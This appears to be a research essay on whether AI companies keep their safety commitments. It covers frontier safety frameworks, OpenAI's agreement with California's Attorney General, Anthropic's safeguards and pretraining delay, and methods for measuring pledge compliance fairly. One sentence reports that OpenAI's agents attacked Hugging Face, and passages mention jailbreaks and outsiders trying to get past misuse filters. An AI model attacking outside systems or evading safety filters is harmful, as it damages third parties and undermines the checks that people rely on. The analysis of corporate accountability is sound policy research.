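Quality also varied among the twelve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practices among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low marks. The study concludes that the commitments are often too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company has kept them. Many companies did keep their promise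 to publish these commitments, which was easy to check.

It is harder still to find out whether a company follows its framework. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic and xAI had substantially implemented theirs and that OpenAI and Z.ai were still doing so, while the status of Google DeepMind's and Meta's was unclear. The judgments on Anthropic and xAI relied on the companies' own answers to a survey. Eight months later, the institute gave xAI a failing grade in its wider index. That index covers much more than frameworks, so the two results don't directly conflict, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on the survey.

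Outsiders can't always tell whether a company has kept a pledge, even one with an exact schedule. OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year and update it if necessary. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that the text had not changed for 17 months and still described the company's old corporate structure. But OpenAI might have reviewed the document on time and decided to leave it alone, and outsiders would not have seen a review that changed nothing.

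### OpenAI's agreement with California

Companies have also kept some specific pledges, so a sample of only missed deadlines and weak documents would understate how often such pledges are kept. One kept pledge came from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a list of commitments, to secure the state's agreement not to object.

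Every director of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation except Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, also sat on the board of the company it controls. OpenAI agreed that within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director would serve only on the foundation's board. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, obtained a parallel commitment to at least two such directors, including the safety committee's chair, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

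For most of the year, OpenAI took no visible action on this commitment. It appointed two directors in July 2026 but put each on both boards. In early September, Not For Private Gain complained that the extra director had still not been appointed. On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts this about six weeks before the deadline, though it was nearly seven weeks if the deadline was one year after the late October restructuring.

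Even this promise is ambiguously worded. California's version refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, and Christiano was not. Delaware's version omits that word, and he clearly meets it. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, but this is probably compatible with serving only on the foundation's board, since the agreement gives Kolter observation rights while requiring him to stay off the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise harsh on OpenAI, accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

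OpenAI kept the promise under conditions that voluntary pledges lack. It made the agreement with a state official, disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's written consent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates labs' voluntary commitments as failing on four of its six measures of governance and notes that labs revise them unilaterally, which OpenAI could not do here. In the cost and detection model, the agreement raised *L*, the loss from breaking the pledge, and *R*, the loss from revising it.

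The promise also required little of OpenAI. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board, so one more independent director can't outvote them. The case shows that OpenAI will meet an exact, public and legally backed deadline when doing so is easy, but not what it would do if the same agreement required it to give up a fifth of its chips.

### The other clauses in the agreement

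The agreement's other promises are a useful comparison because OpenAI made them all to the same official on the same day. One of the vaguest is to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". Almost any safety feature would satisfy it, so California would probably find a breach very hard to prove.

OpenAI also agreed to publish its Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. This commitment takes no effort to keep, and anyone can check it. That may help explain why the Charter stayed on OpenAI's website after Altman issued new principles that left out the Charter's promise to assist a rival.

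The most demanding clause is probably the one requiring OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not what stockholders would gain, when they deal with safety and security. The clause is quite specific about what directors may consider, but nobody outside the boardroom can observe what they did consider. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions it counts as being about safety and security.

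OpenAI's safety committee can also require the company to halt a release. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody had resisted. If that is right, OpenAI has kept a promise that could be expensive. But the public knows about this only because of the lawsuit, and doesn't know how long the delays lasted or which models they affected.

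The company must also give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, but whether it has done so is similarly unclear. The coalition found that the foundation had hired staff for its grants and general operations, but saw no public sign of anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. As with a zero in the White House scores, this could mean that nobody has been assigned the work or that the assignment hasn't been made public.

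OpenAI also agreed to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress towards its mission. It is easy to check whether the report has been published, but the agreement doesn't specify the minimum it must contain. Not For Private Gain asked for specific figures on the safety committee's staff and funding, which OpenAI could leave out without obviously breaching the clause.

### Costlier pledges that companies kept

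Anthropic provides the best example of a company keeping a demanding promise. Its policy required stricter safeguards (ASL-3) for models that crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it activated the safeguards as a precaution. Zhang and colleagues report that this strengthened security for the model's weights and protection against jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

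Anthropic could probably have argued that the evidence was too weak to require any action, which makes its decision to act more impressive. Outsiders could see the announcement and try to jailbreak the model, but they had to trust Anthropic about most of the security protecting the model's weights. It is also unclear how much of a burden the safeguards were for Anthropic. They were a much lighter burden than the pause it later removed from its policy, because it did not have to withhold the model.

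In 2026, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation work when its model Astra approached the framework's critical level for hacking ability, according to Not For Private Gain. The pause was consistent with the framework, but it came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, when regulators and journalists were watching closely. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for that level to the framework before any model got there, but none were ready, and it worked out the details under pressure.

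### What remains once cost is considered

How much work a promise took explains more of this record than its wording or visibility. Among the concrete White House promises that anyone could check, the number of companies that earned credit ranged from all 16, for joining a consortium, to four, for setting up a bounty, contest or prize for AI flaws. The director deadline and the Seoul frameworks fit the same pattern. Adding one director was easy, and OpenAI did it. Writing a framework took more work, and 60 percent of signatories did so. Only 30 percent wrote one with thresholds and conditions for stopping both development and deployment.

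Using ease to explain which commitments were kept risks circular reasoning, since joining a consortium looks easy partly because everyone did it. Comparing the six members of the Frontier Model Forum with the other ten companies provides a partial check. A leading lab that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities can publish the results with little extra work, while a company that runs no such tests would have to start from nothing. Five of the six members published safety evaluations, and none of the other ten did. All six extended their bug bounties to AI, compared with one of the other ten. The commitments' wording and visibility were the same for both groups, so neither can explain the difference.

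The difference was smaller for vague promises. All six members earned credit for advancing safety research and for protecting children, and so did five or six of the others. Almost any large company can cite some research or a charitable partnership, whether or not it made the promise.

How close a promise is to what a company was already doing seems to matter more than whether the company can afford to keep it. Apple and Nvidia were among the ten non-members, and both could easily have afforded a bug bounty for AI. Some of the ten may have had no models that the White House commitments covered, which would also explain the pattern.

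Checkability still seems to help somewhat. The Seoul deadline probably led some companies to publish frameworks they would otherwise have written later or not at all, and OpenAI found its extra director while a watchdog was tracking the delay. Both promises called for a single public act by a fixed date. Companies were much less reliable when a promise required continuing work or gave critics something to use against them, even when anyone could see the failure.

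## What could mislead a comparison of specific and vague pledges?

Much of what the public knows about AI labs' pledges comes from breaches that someone happened to notice, at a few companies that chose their own wording. A count of kept and broken pledges based on this record could make specific pledges look either more or less likely to be kept than vague ones, even if the wording had no effect on what the companies did.

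### Detection bias

Suppose companies break half of their specific pledges and half of their vague ones. Observers catch 80 percent of the broken specific pledges but only 10 percent of the broken vague ones. For every 100 pledges of each kind, they will record 40 broken specific pledges and five broken vague ones, so specific pledges will appear to be broken eight times as often.

With the same catch rates, vague pledges could even appear to be kept more often than specific ones when they are actually kept less often. If companies broke 20 percent of specific pledges and 90 percent of vague ones, observers would record 16 failures among the specific pledges and only nine among the vague ones.

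Researchers could correct for unnoticed breaches if they knew what share observers catch. For example, if observers catch 80 percent of specific breaches and 10 percent of vague ones, then 40 recorded specific breaches and 5 recorded vague ones each imply 50 actual breaches. But nobody knows how many vague breaches go unnoticed, and a small change in the estimate can change the result greatly. If observers catch 5 percent of vague breaches instead of 10, five recorded breaches among 100 vague pledges imply that companies broke all of them. It is safer to choose the pledges before anyone knows how they turned out and then investigate each one equally hard. It will still be unclear whether companies kept some of the vague pledges, and researchers should report those separately instead of counting them as kept.

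The results also depend on the burden of proof. If outsiders can't see whether a company kept a pledge, it looks kept to a journalist who needs evidence of a breach, but broken to researchers who need evidence of compliance, as in the White House scoring. Two careful studies of one company could therefore reach different conclusions from the same facts.

### Stringency

Companies may break specific pledges more often simply because those pledges tend to be more demanding. Suppose that 80 of 100 specific pledges are demanding, but only 20 of 100 vague ones are, and that companies break 60 percent of demanding pledges and 10 percent of easy ones, regardless of wording. They would then break 50 of the specific pledges and 20 of the vague ones, entirely because of the difference in difficulty.

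Demanding pledges could be compared only with other demanding pledges, but, as with emissions targets, the size of the number in a pledge is a poor guide to how demanding it is. When Anthropic announced its six-week pretraining delay in November 2026, it also said it would wait 14 days before using new frontier models in research on making AI more capable. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reported estimates of both measures by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait postpones the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

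Those estimates measure the effect on AI progress, not the burden on Anthropic. Releasing a model late can lose the company sales even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. A researcher would have to choose which effect to measure before looking at which pledges survived.

Researchers can also adjust too much for stringency, because exact wording itself makes a pledge more demanding. Suppose a researcher scores "a fifth of our compute" as demanding and "substantial compute" as easy, then compares only pledges with equal scores. This removes part of the effect that the erosion argument predicts. A better score would be based on how demanding each pledge would be for a company that tried in good faith to do what a reasonable reader expected. The two compute pledges would then get similar scores, and any difference in how well they were kept could count as evidence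 about the wording.

### Selection

Companies also choose which promises to make exact. A lab that already publishes two safety reports a year can easily promise two a year. The same lab may not know how many chips it can spare next year, so it promises "substantial" compute. If labs keep 57 of 60 exact promises of the safe kind and 20 of 40 vague promises about uncertain things, exact promises have a 95 percent success rate and vague ones 50 percent. A law requiring the lab to put a number on its compute would probably improve compliance less than these rates suggest, because the exact promises were easier to keep in the first place.

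A company that needs to impress people has the opposite incentive, to promise something specific and difficult. Anthropic had reasons to want to impress people in November. It made its announcement less than two weeks after its stock market debut, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of the debut, and that a coalition had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The same article reports that the company's shares opened roughly 7 percent higher after the announcement, though one morning's trading isn't enough to tell why.

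Amodei describes another incentive in the essay that contains the pledges. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. A lab gains more from this if its good practices, such as a 14-day wait, are easy to name.

Amodei wants a law to set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days initially, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) pointed out that his own company, Anthropic, chose a much shorter one. Anthropic could have chosen a short wait both to get credit for having one and to be sure of keeping to it. The choice could also have an innocent explanation, since Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer.

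### Few cases

By one count, four leading AI companies reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. If the same growth in military demand led all four to do so, the reversals could be one piece of evidence that prohibitions erode rather than four.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are especially hard to treat as separate cases. They compete for the same customers and researchers, Anthropic's Dario Amodei used to work at OpenAI, and Google has invested in Anthropic. They also face public pressure at the same time. In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both said that AI development needed to slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". This came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over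 security concerns*, 2026).

Labs' pledges overlapped again on November 30. A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which covered many of the same topics. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that they wrote that OpenAI had taken a step similar to Anthropic's training delay with its own next flagship model. If both companies keep to their delays, or both abandon them, the second result will add much less evidence than the first.

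If the results of *n* cases have a correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, three labs count as one and a half independent labs. The formula also applies to clauses in a document that one team revises all at once. Forty clauses with a correlation of only 0.1 count as about eight independent clauses.

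### How the choice of outcome changes the verdict

Even with perfect information, the answer depends on what the researcher counts as lasting. For example, whether OpenAI's compute pledge outlasted the mission description in its tax returns depends on the measure.

| Measure | 20 percent compute pledge | Mission description |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the text | OpenAI has never withdrawn it | OpenAI revised it five times in eight years |
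| Compliance in conduct | OpenAI broke it, as Leike had explained it | Nobody has agreed on what would break it |
| Time until failure | Less than a year, judged by conduct | Two years, judged by the first lost promise |

A researcher who compares only the wording of the pledges will conclude that the numerical compute pledge was more durable than the mission. Comparing conduct gives a result only for the compute pledge. The times in the last row measure different events, so they aren't directly comparable. On the loosest reading, the compute pledge hasn't failed, because its four-year window is still open.

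Comparing the share of pledges that failed can also mislead when the pledges have been in force for different lengths of time. Suppose four of ten specific pledges and four of ten vague ones have failed, but the specific pledges were in force for a combined 20 years and the vague ones for 80. The specific pledges then failed once every five years on average, and the vague ones once every 20.

Comparing pledges by how long they last can make specific pledges with deadlines look worse than vague ones. A promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 ends when the company publishes it, so it would rank below a mission statement that a company ignored for a decade.

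### A better test

A better test would start from archived documents. Researchers would pick a date and separately list each clause of every pledge in force on that date, including dull clauses that nobody has written about.

Two people would then score every clause without knowing whether it was kept, seeing only the old wording with the company's name removed. For specificity, they could count how many details the wording fixes, out of the six that a pledge can leave open, such as its base or deadline. For verifiability, they would write down what evidence an outsider could get. For stringency, they would estimate how much keeping the pledge in good faith would demand beyond what the company was already doing.

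It would be hard to keep the scorers from knowing which pledges were kept. Anyone who follows the field knows what happened to Anthropic's commitment to pause, and a language model may have been trained on text about it. Scorers could mark every clause they recognise, and the researchers could check whether the result holds without those clauses.

The next step is to compare exact and vague clauses within the same document, because pooling documents can create an apparent difference where there is none.

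| | Exact clauses weakened | Vague clauses weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A, which rewrote most of its policy | 24 of 30 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Lab B, which made small edits | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Both together | 25 of 40 (63%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |

Neither lab treated exact clauses worse than vague ones. Exact clauses appear to fare worse in the bottom row only because the lab that rewrote its policy had more of them. The comparison should also match clauses by stringency.

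Researchers would check each clause on fixed dates and whenever something fell due, and record whether the company had fulfilled the pledge, was still keeping it, had revised it, or had broken it while the original wording was still in force. Once a company revises a pledge, it can no longer break the original version. Medical researchers call a similar problem competing risks, because a patient who dies of one disease can no longer die of another.

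How a comparison treats revised pledges matters because companies are most likely to revise the pledges they are about to break. Suppose a company has 100 pledges, revises 30 in the first year and breaks seven of the other 70 in the second. It broke only 10 percent of the pledges it left alone, but only 63 of the original 100 are still intact. The clearest report would give both outcomes as shares of the original 100, with 30 percent revised and 7 percent broken.

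### What Zhu's data could supply

For the text side of this test, researchers could start with the data behind *Silent Revision*, which Zhu has released with open licences, the coding rules and copies of the safety frameworks. Each entry includes the wording before and after a revision, or whichever of the two exists, and records what happened to the commitment. The data doesn't include scores for specificity, verifiability or stringency, but researchers could add them by showing scorers only the earlier wording.

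About 536 of the entries are commitments that a later revision could have weakened. If a third of them were exact, a simple comparison of weakening rates would have a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. Allowing for correlation between clauses would widen that margin, so the data could reveal a large effect of wording but probably not a small one.

One coding rule could bias the result. Zhu counts it as a material change if a company drops a named item from a list that begins with "including". A company can therefore weaken a clause that names five tests in five ways, while "test appropriately" contains no named item to drop. Researchers could guard against this by also comparing how often companies remove clauses entirely, since a company can remove either kind.

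The data also leave out many periods when little changed. Zhu fully traced 12 of the 19 pairs of consecutive versions for the main analysis. Five of the other seven are Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy. Leaving out small updates makes commitments look shorter-lived than they are. Dates can also be unreliable, because companies replaced nine files without a new version label, and two of those replacements made material changes.

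### Why conduct needs company records

To find out whether a lab did what its framework required, someone would need the lab's own records, such as those showing how it allocated its chips, when it ran its safety tests, and which models its researchers used for which projects.

Anthropic has partly allowed this. Its embedded evaluators come from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Nolan (2026) described their access as permanent. Evaluators can evidently publish some of what they learn. The Straits Times noted that METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

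To test the two predictions, evaluators would need to record every clause on a complete list as kept, broken or impossible to determine. They could publish the totals without revealing trade secrets. Checking only the clauses that worried them would reintroduce detection bias. Selection bias would also return if only labs that expected good results let evaluators in. The comparison would therefore be much stronger if a law required the same access everywhere, as Amodei has proposed.

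### Pledges to watch

Anthropic made several pledges in Amodei's essay that differ in how specific and how visible they are. They offer an unusual chance to write down predictions before anyone knows which ones will be kept.

The training delay runs from November to January, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The delay is a weak test because some of it may already have passed when Amodei announced it and the rest is short, so both predictions suggest that Anthropic will keep it. Outsiders also can't see when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's repost asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham.

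The 14-day wait is a much better test because it applies to every new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls it hopelessly short. Even if six more model generations follow once AI starts rapidly improving itself, the waits would total only 84 days. The wording also lets Anthropic decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as "aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models. Because the wait is an experiment, the company could end it without breaking its word.

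Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. This pledge has no number or date, and Anthropic decides when the classifiers have improved enough. But any general release will be public, and outsiders can then try to get past the filters.

Amodei makes his vaguest pledge in parentheses, where it is easy to miss. He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Keeping this pledge would hurt the company more than keeping any other in the essay, and outsiders could not tell when its leaders had reached that belief.

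The essay contains no pledge that is both exact and easy to check, but Anthropic's safety framework has one, which promises a Risk Report every three to six months. The table shows what each of the two predictions implies for each pledge.

| Pledge | If specific pledges erode first | If specific pledges last longest |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait (specific, hidden) | Anthropic ends the experiment or narrows which models count | Anthropic keeps the wait or lengthens it, at least if evaluators publish what they find |
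| Risk Report every three to six months (specific, visible) | Reports come late, or Anthropic lengthens the interval | Reports come on time |
| Release pause (vague, visible) | Anthropic goes on endorsing its standard, whatever it releases | Anthropic resumes releases with little evidence of better filters |
| Promise to stop (vague, hidden) | Anthropic keeps repeating it | Anthropic quietly stops mentioning it |

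The 14-day wait and the release pause are the most useful pair to compare, because the same company announced both on the same day and both could delay its products. To score them fairly, someone should settle the terms now. For instance, any model that Anthropic presents as its most capable could count as advancing the frontier, and the company could publish how many harmful requests its filters missed before and after the pause. A review at the end of 2027 would probably cover several new models.

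Press reports won't be enough to score the pledges. Johnson described the six weeks as a delay to the model's public release, but Amodei applied that figure to pretraining and gave no length for the release pause. Anyone who relied on Johnson's account would check the wrong date. Amodei published the pledges on his personal website, so a researcher who read only Anthropic's framework would miss them, although he hopes to formalise these steps over time.

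It is too early to say whether Anthropic is following any of these pledges. The first news reports repeated Amodei's account without independent evidence. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, wrote that the release pause had already delayed some launches, but that claim also came from Amodei's essay. The first chance to check is in January, when Anthropic will have to start pretraining or extend the delay.
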